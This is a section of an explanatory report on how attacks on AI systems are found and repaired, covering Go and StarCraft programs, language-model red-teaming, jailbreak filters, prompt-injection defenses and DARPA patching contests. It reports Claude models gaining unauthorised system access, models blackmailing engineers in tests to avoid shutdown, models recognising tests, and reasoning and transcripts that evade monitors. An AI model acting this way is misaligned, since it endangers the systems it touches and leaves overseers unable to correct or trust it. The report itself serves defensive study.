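In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the best response is paper, so paper is added. The solution to the game with just those two is to always play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the collection, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No reply can beat this, so the process stops. The self-play learner cycled through the same three strategies forever because it forgot each one when it learned the next.

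In Go, training could lead an oracle to discover rings, because it would be rewarded only for beating the current mixture. But every addition needs a new training run, and there may be thousands of kinds of ring to add. Tseng and colleagues suggested this method as a possible defense for Go programs but did not test it.

DeepMind used a related idea for the later version of AlphaStar that it described in *Nature* in 2019. The training league contained three types of player:

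- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old opponents that they had forgotten how to beat.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents and did not have to be good at anything else.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

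The developers periodically reset the exploiters to a network trained on human games. This made the exploiters more likely to search for new weaknesses than to keep refining attacks on old ones, and gave them starting strategies from outside the league.

The league matched players more often with past opponents they were losing to. One of its rules weighted each opponent by (1 − w)², where w is the player's win rate against that opponent. A player with win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three opponents would meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games matched by this rule.

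AlphaStar later ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's public server. It earned that ranking against ordinary opponents, who had not trained for thousands of games against a copy of its final version.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

The most complete test of self-auditing in Go is a nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues. They began with a KataGo network from June 2022 and the original ring attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the repaired network until the attacker won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget.

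KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The official project had given a far smaller share to ring positions. The team chose 18% because preliminary tests suggested that KataGo would learn the defense quickly without losing much general strength. But the final network lost 66% of games to the network it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits.

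Each repair worked against the attacker it was meant for. At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against that attacker, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from all of them. With very little search, every version remained easy to beat.

The ninth attacker, which the network had not trained against, won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits. The team then tested the network against two more attackers that had never played its intermediate versions. One started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings, and the other started from the finished version.

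| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the final network's | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 26% | not given | 59% |
| New attacker, early start | under 5% | 81% | 4% |
| New attacker, later start | 9% | 91% | 5% |

All three used rings, even though KataGo had just spent nine rounds learning to defend them. After 500 processor-days, the attacker with the early start was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired network.

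The repairs did help when KataGo searched more. Before any repair, the original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and neither new attacker came close to that. The ninth-round attacker did much better, but it had more training and had practised against each intermediate version in turn. An outsider would not normally have those versions, so a developer may make attacks harder by keeping them private.

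### The cost of looking

The nine attack runs took 5,114 processor-days and the nine repairs took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. In the fourth round, the attack took 1,195 processor-days and the repair took 8, although the team thinks a better training schedule would have cut the attack by about 420.

The ratio falls to about 15 to 1 without the ninth attacker, which no repair used. Adding the 2,223 days spent on the original attacker, which the first repair did use, raises it to about 22 to 1. By any of these counts, finding a weakness took far more days than fixing it. *Adversarial policies in Go* likewise describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy".

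Libratus did not have to search for its own weaknesses, because its opponents' bets exposed them. A system that audits itself has to do both the search and the repair, so being able to rewrite its strategy overnight helps little if finding the weaknesses takes weeks. If the search takes 18 times as long as the repair, it uses about 95% of the total time. Doubling the speed of the search would then reduce the total by 47%, while doubling the speed of the repair would reduce it by less than 3%.

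An outside attacker also needs to find only one weakness, while the developer has to close them all. The nine-round defense added about 6,600 processor-days to KataGo's training, including those used for its attackers. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits took about 1,400 processor-days. The developer's main advantages are time before release and, usually, a larger budget.

An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that a system is safe. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against KataGo, but the ninth beat all the earlier versions, so the team thinks the weaker attackers had got stuck on poor strategies. The original ring attacker had made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly improved.

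The attacker's starting point also seems to matter. When the team started an attacker from KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, and the team gave up. The attacker might have improved eventually, but a copy of a program may be a poor starting point for finding that program's weaknesses.

A developer can also search for bad situations without training a whole opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for a program that plays a football video game. The method divided the pitch into 160 areas and stored the worst situation found so far with the ball in each area. It then repeatedly altered a stored situation and kept the new version if the program did even worse relative to other programs given the same start. Storing results by area makes the search cover the whole pitch instead of returning to one weakness.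 But the developer has to choose the categories in advance, and before 2022 few people would have thought to sort Go positions by whether they contained a large ring.

### Training language models against attackers

Developers of language models call this kind of deliberate attack *red-teaming*. Two common forms are *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden, and *prompt injections*, instructions that an outsider plants in something the model reads. Developers have usually trained models on fixed collections of attacks, which leaves the models exposed to new ones.

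OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Several groups have since trained the attacker and defender together, so each has to respond to changes in the other.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and another model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which stops the defender from refusing everything.

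The researchers proved that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, which scores below zero, the attacker could do better by always using that prompt, but at equilibrium neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The guarantee depends on the judge being right about what is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

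Training against a changing defender produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86% of its attempts, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attempts. The researchers ran their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that adapts to the model, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. An attack that works over several turns of conversation still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

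Self-RedTeam also took only 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, so looking for weaknesses does not always take many times as long as repairing them. A language model can attempt an attack by writing a single prompt, while a Go attacker has to play a whole game. But a quick search may find mainly the easy weaknesses, and the multi-turn result suggests that Self-RedTeam missed many others.

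### Separate attackers and independent tests

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argued against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model able to write harmful attacks when asked cannot be a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role. An attacker rewarded for any failure by the defender can succeed by making it produce gibberish, so AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting useful answers to harmful requests and evasive answers to harmless ones.

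The Meta team tested its defender and Self-RedTeam's with the same adaptive attacks. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG produces unreadable text and requires access to the model's weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Added training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
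| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but no better against unreadable ones, which its attacker never learned to write. The Llama version also became less useful, complying with 69.9% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, compared with 98.8% before training.

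Results also depend heavily on who measures them. Self-RedTeam's developers found that PAIR succeeded against the Qwen version 18.5% of the time, while Paulus and colleagues found a rate of 37.2%. Paulus and colleagues also found a higher rate for the original model, so differences in the tests probably explain part of the gap. But the measured improvement differed too, with Self-RedTeam cutting PAIR's successes by 39% in its developers' tests and only 17% in the tests by Paulus and colleagues.

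AdvGame's developers also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. When they replaced it with one that had learned only the correct output format, the failure rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on one set of adversarial prompts, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on another.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found an imbalance like the one in Go. When both models started without special training, the defender soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The team therefore trained the attacker alone first. A larger attacker also produced a better defender, which failed on 21.2% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 31.7% for a defender trained with a smaller attacker.

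But the Microsoft attacker settled on a few ways of presenting its requests, and two techniques for preserving variety did not fix this. The researchers think this may be why the defender still failed on 24% of a collection of older jailbreaks, down from 39.3% before training. *CHASE* (2026) reports better results for another jointly trained defender, whose average harm score fell by 43.2% across five attacks not used in its training.

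### OpenAI's automated red-teamer

These academic experiments used small models, but OpenAI has applied the same approach to the models it sells. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company recently used for the final training stage of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection against agents, models that use tools such as browsers and email.

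In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, much as AlphaStar trained against a league. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses specific to each model. Attackers trained without a changing defender also did worse against models not seen in training.

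OpenAI's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Practice on the target probably explains part of this difference. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could test attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried.

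OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against the main GPT-5.6 model. That model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user rather than from a web page or document. At that rate, someone who made 10,000 similar attempts would expect about five successes.

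OpenAI also ran harder tests, using some of the strongest attacks and several whole groups of tasks that it had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between about 50% and 89% of these attacks, although scoring errors meant that even a perfect model might not have reached 100%. In a repeat of the scenarios that people had attacked, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, without the additional safeguards its models have in actual use.

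GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 only by trying them during the test. KataGo's repairs also looked successful until the team trained attackers against the repaired network. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished model and measure GPT-Red's success rate again. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers as its models improve.

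## How fast are deployed language models repaired, and do the repairs hold?

OpenAI used its automated attacker to repair GPT-5.6 before releasing it. After a release, outsiders also find weaknesses, and the developer has to repair a product already in use. KataGo's developers did this by retraining the network and publishing a new one. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can also change the software around the model, which is usually much quicker than retraining.

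### What stays fixed after release

A deployed model's weights normally don't change until its developer releases a new version, but other parts of the product can change sooner, including the model's *context*. This is the text the model works from, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the model has opened. Some products also store notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations, which carries corrections forward, but usually only for that user.

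Developers can also add a filter, often a smaller model, that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the main model or harmful answers before they reach the user. They can retrain the filter without changing the main model, and the retrained filter protects every user as soon as it is deployed.

A filter can stop an exploit while leaving the underlying weakness in the model's weights. The weakness can be exploited again if an attacker gets past the filter or someone runs the model without it. Developers sometimes remove such protections on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for testing, and a configuration error had given them internet access.

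At least one company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, updates a model's weights from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it trains its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it if it hasn't. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

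Cursor had already trained Tab, its code-completion model, in a similar way. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that Tab received over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 83 times in five hours, among about 83 million requests.

This kind of feedback works best for faults that annoy users. A programmer who gets bad code will reject it, but someone who jailbreaks a model has no reason to complain. Cursor's five-hour cycle therefore shows how quickly a company can change a model's weights, not how quickly it can repair a security weakness. Live training also gives users some influence over the weights, whatever their intentions.

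Frequent training can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call *forgetting*. *Continual learning* is the study of how to add new knowledge without this loss. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations, and the models had to learn new ones while still making good predictions for old ones. Keeping all the old data and repeatedly retraining on it is often impractical in such factories. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

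That result concerns factory machines, but a language model's developer faces a similar risk that a new repair will undo an earlier one or weaken an unrelated ability. Cursor's tests before each release can catch such damage only in the abilities they measure.

### Repairing a filter from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that even strong defenses had failed publicly within hours of release. They therefore proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them and quickly block each new kind. They also measured how much of an attack a developer needs to see before it can block similar ones.

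Their experiment covered six families of jailbreak and three language models, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. The team tried five ways of updating the defenses. The most successful had four steps:

1. Collect one or more successful jailbreaks from each family.
2. Have a language model imitate each example, making 1,000 attempts per family to produce similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests.
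3. Retrain the filter on these imitations, together with the original examples and ordinary harmless requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The team then tested the filter on new jailbreaks from the same families and on altered versions that it had not trained on. After retraining on one example from each family, the filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the same-family jailbreaks and 93.6% for the altered versions. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about 1 in 500 same-family jailbreaks and 1 in 30 altered ones would succeed afterwards.

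The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the team retrained the filter without them, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests combined, compared with about 1.3% with them. The imitations helped the filter cover a range of similar attacks, much as Libratus also used each new response for nearby bet sizes. Another method, which generated text-matching rules to block jailbreaks, also did well on the familiar versions, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones.

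However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody had developed an attack against the updated filter. KataGo's repairs also worked against attacks prepared beforehand. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew about the method might find ways around it.

"Rapid" in this experiment refers to the number of examples, not hours. The researchers supplied the examples and assumed that a developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. They warned against relying on this approach alone where one harmful answer could cause serious damage.

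### How long developers take

Developers seldom publish how long they take to repair a weakness after finding it in a model. Anthropic's account of the unauthorised access gives a partial example. The company reported the three incidents on July 30, 2026, and on August 31 described some of the changes it had made over the previous month. It was still investigating, so the repairs may have been incomplete.

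Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full interval was longer for the model faults. Anthropic had already described both in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models, but had not eliminated them before the incidents. A general tendency in a model's behaviour may lack the definite correction that a configuration error has.

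At one find a day, one-month repairs would leave about 30 weaknesses open on average, compared with 0.2 if repairs took five hours.

AI systems may speed up repairs. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to correct one type of failure at a time. It improved results on the chosen benchmarks for all ten types, which included privacy violations, without reducing the models' capabilities. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would hold after extensive further training on other tasks, and it cautioned that automated evaluations are only a rough measure of misbehaviour in real use.

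Anthropic has also automated part of the search for weaknesses in its filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. The comparison covered filters for biological weapons between April and September 2026. Anthropic aimed to match or exceed the combined findings of hundreds of bounty participants by January 2027, and announced in October that it had done so. A developer that finds as many jailbreaks as its bounty participants can start some repairs before any outsider has the exploit.

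Failures may be getting harder to notice during ordinary use, though. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of this reasoning now happens inside the network without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

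The monitoring systems have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts built to evade the best current monitors. Even a five-hour repair process can't start if the monitor misses the exploit.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose an attack can use either of two disguises and a filter can detect only one of them. If the developer chooses the filter first, the attacker can pick the disguise it misses and always succeed. If the attacker chooses first, the developer can pick the matching filter and always block the attack. If both choose at random without seeing the other's choice, the attack succeeds half the time. Each side has the same abilities in all three cases, and only the order in which they choose differs.

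Developers often test a new defense on a published collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead developed new attacks against 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers repeatedly proposed attacks, tested them on the defended system and used the results to improve the next attempts. They used several kinds of automated search and an online competition with over 500 participants.

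| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's context | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that detect attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | 2 | 76% for one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed in every case |

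The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the types of defense, but they show that the original scores were a poor guide to performance against adaptive attacks. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, had a reported failure rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% against an adaptive one.

Human competitors were still better attackers than the automated search in late 2025. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the competitors, because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone in a large group broke it.

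Even if the true success rate of attacks were only 2%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker can do better by using each failed attempt to choose the next one.

Nasr and colleagues think training on a fixed set of attacks fails because the model learns to handle those examples and little else. In image recognition, the only adversarial training that gave meaningful protection kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even that worked only against the kinds of attack it included. This supports training an attacker and defender together, as OpenAI and others have done.

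The defenses in these tests could not change while the attackers worked on them, but a company that noticed a series of failed attempts could update its filter before one succeeded. The side that moved last did very well in both Peng and colleagues' study, where it was the defender, and Nasr and colleagues' study, where it was the attacker. In practice, the two sides take turns, so the result depends on how quickly each can respond.

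Neither experiment measured this. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The attacker may also be able to hide most of its work. Three of the four filters in their test were not proprietary, and someone with a copy of a filter can practise on it in private, so the developer would see only the finished attack. If the attacker has to practise on the developer's own service, each attempt gives the developer a chance to detect the attack and respond.

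### Limiting what an agent can do

A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, but a developer can sometimes prevent the harm by limiting what an agent is permitted to do. For example, an agent asked to summarise hotel reviews might read one containing a prompt injection that tells it to send money. If the agent has permission only to read reviews for this task, it cannot make the payment, however the attacker words the instruction.

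*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such limits with filters. Its attacker was much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used. It was not told which defense was in place, only whether its prompt injections succeeded. A language model used these results to revise each injection over six rounds. The table gives success rates against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

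| Defense | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defense, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the filters stopped some attacks. Against Progent, another system that limits actions, it succeeded 7.7% of the time. DRIFT's failures rose partly because it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. That judgment is a kind of filter, and attackers can search for wording that misleads it.

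These numbers also depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised PIGuard's failure rate from zero to only 4.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed against fixed attacks just 0.3% of the time even without a defense, so a test that used only that model and those attacks would have made any defense look excellent.

PIGuard also did much better in these tests than in those by Nasr and colleagues, where its failure rate reached 71%. The two groups used different models and also gave their attackers different information. Nasr and colleagues let theirs see the filter's confidence score as well as whether it had flagged the attack. An attacker with this score can tell when a failed attempt nearly succeeded.

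The precision of the user's request also mattered. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specified everything, such as the exact text of a new address. In the second, the user named the action but left the details to a document, as in a request to pay a particular bill. In the third, the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list.

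On GPT-4o-mini without a defense, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of the first group, 63.9% of the second and 87.5% of the third. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of the first group and 54.2% of the third. A filter cannot simply block instructions in a document if the user has asked the agent to follow them. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, which limit actions, the success rate stayed at or below 11% in every group. Some of the researchers behind these tests also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

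These limits can also prevent legitimate work, which sometimes requires an action that the system has ruled out. With no attack present, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, which stops untrusted information from influencing important actions, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Filters did not necessarily preserve more legitimate work, since PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

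Limits on an agent's actions are most useful when the system can decide what the task requires before the agent reads anything untrusted. These limits do not depend on the wording of the attack, so an attacker gains much less from knowing the defense in advance. If the user lets a document determine which action to take, the system may have to either block useful work or permit harmful work. Action limits also offer little protection against jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful, so developers still have to rely on filters or model training for those.

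### How far corrective training spreads

Training can change a model's tendencies, so one correction could in principle also improve its behaviour in untested situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens. Earlier Claude models had sometimes seriously misbehaved in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training had mostly used ordinary conversations and had not carried over to situations where the model used tools and acted on its own.

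Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving properly in situations that resembled three tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples in which the model also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%. The reasons appeared in the answer a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning for these examples.

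In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice, which Claude had revised to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

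On a broader automated audit that did not resemble the training examples, the model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour. By contrast, the researchers report that training on cases like the original tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. They warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

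A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. In a pre-release audit, Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to reduce its awareness of being tested. Without such a check, a developer cannot easily tell whether a repair worked or the model has learned to recognise the tests.

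Some evidence suggests that broader corrections can last. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from such material persisted through further reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. This fits what happened with KataGo, where training on hand-made positions fixed the flying dagger opening but not the much larger family of ring attacks.

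Broad corrections remain difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results on older models, after trying many variations of the training data.

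## What happened in contests where machines patched software under attack?

Developers of language models seldom publish repair times, but the organisers of some software security contests have timed and scored repairs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held one such contest in Las Vegas in August 2016 as the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA (2016) called it the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines.

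Seven systems each ran their own copies of the same small network programs, called services. The organisers had planted flaws in every service. Each system had to find the flaws, use them to attack its rivals and patch its own copies, with no human help.

### The rules of the 2016 final

The final lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes and used 82 services, with about 15 active in a typical round. To prove that an attack worked, a system had to make a rival's service crash in a controlled way or reveal four bytes of secret data.

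Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers designed the scoring. For each service in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × attack.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke some of the service's functions or raised its running time or memory use by more than 5%. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service and 1 if any did. Attack was 1 plus the share of rivals that the system broke into. A working service that nobody had broken into therefore earned 200 points even if its owner attacked no one, and a break-in cut this to 100.

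Installing a patch set the service's availability to zero for one round. The organisers wanted to reproduce the harm downtime causes in practice and discourage teams from constantly replacing software. During that round, rivals could also download the patched program and look for flaws in it.

### When patching paid

fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used DARPA's raw data to calculate what an entrant that did nothing would have scored. The answer was 258,500 points, enough for third place. If nobody had broken into its services, the same entrant would have earned 284,400, so attacks would have cost it 25,900.

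Those totals allow a rough comparison of patching strategies, assuming that every patch is flawless and the system never attacks. A system that patched all 82 services before any attack would lose 200 points per service to one round of downtime, or 16,400 points in total. But Price and colleagues report that rivals broke into only 20 services, so a system that patched just those would have had much less downtime. For each one, it would lose 100 points in the round of the first break-in, 100 more while submitting the patch and 200 during the downtime.

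| Strategy | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Never patch | 25,900 |
| Patch every service before any attack | 16,400 |
| Patch a service after the first break-in | 8,000 |

The most economical strategy depends on noticing the break-in, which was difficult. Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the third-placed team's account, explains that a system could detect when its services crashed, but crashes did not reliably indicate a successful attack.

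Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, patched almost everything. The team had assumed that rivals would break into about 70% of the services, but the true figure was 24%. Of the 78 services it patched, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw the patches from 10 because they broke the program and from 7 because they slowed it too much. A software bug also made it submit some patches more than once, and it lost about 17,000 points to downtime in all.

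The team later recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

Patching everything would have scored higher than never patching if the patches had been flawless, but with Mechanical Phish's actual patches it scored 12,613 points lower. The best strategy used the system's own attacks to decide which services to patch, on the assumption that rivals could soon copy those attacks. These recalculations hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, but some systems may have held back attacks that no longer worked on anyone, and those attacks might have worked on a system that never patched.

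In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, patches helped keep attackers out. Rivals broke into 12 of Mechanical Phish's services, the fewest of any team, compared with 16 for the winner, Mayhem. But Mayhem patched only ten services, and it won with 270,042 points despite being out of action for much of the second half. Brumley (2018), who led the company that built Mayhem, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, keeping the flawed program could be the better choice unless an attack seemed likely. According to Computerworld, one patch by Rubeus, Raytheon's entry, used so much processor time that it slowed other services, so Rubeus removed it and stayed vulnerable.

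A system that must keep working during a repair has to weigh the loss from an attack against the loss from the repair. Libratus did not face this trade-off because it computed its repairs overnight, when nobody was playing.

DARPA wanted the machines to correct individual flaws, but many used general hardening, which makes a program harder to attack whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. Hardening normally slows a program down, but the organisers had padded the services with useless data and calculations. Some teams removed the padding, which let them add hardening without a penalty.

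Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. This is weak evidence that the patches were sound, because few teams examined rivals' patches closely. Shellphish considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous to analyse in depth, since they could contain code designed to crash analysis tools. Several teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, but no rival did.

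Mayhem then entered the annual contest for human teams at the same conference and finished last of fifteen. Brumley notes that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

### The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next such contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software instead of specially written services. In the final, seven systems built around language models worked for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

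On average, the systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes. If a developer could install patches that quickly and attackers found one flaw a day, an average of 0.03 flaws would be open at any time. In practice, a project's maintainers have to review a patch first, and users then have to install it. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 for each successful result, such as a proof that a flaw existed or a working patch.

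The scoring rewarded repair more than it had in 2016. A patch was worth up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two, and both lost value over time. The systems did not attack each other, so they lost no points for downtime and no opponent could adapt to get round their patches. The organisers instead tested each patch against the proofs submitted by all seven teams, which is a broader check than one team's own proof.

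Reliability had a large effect on the ranking. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final by researchers including several competitors, found that the second- and third-placed systems stopped working about halfway through. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, kept going and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. About half of the planted flaws were within reach of a single basic technique, so a simple system that ran reliably could have finished in the top three.

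The program shadowsocks had the same mistake in five places in one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including places where they had not shown that an attack would work. The Go program KataGo rarely generalised this well from its training on rings of stones.

### How can anyone tell that a patch works?

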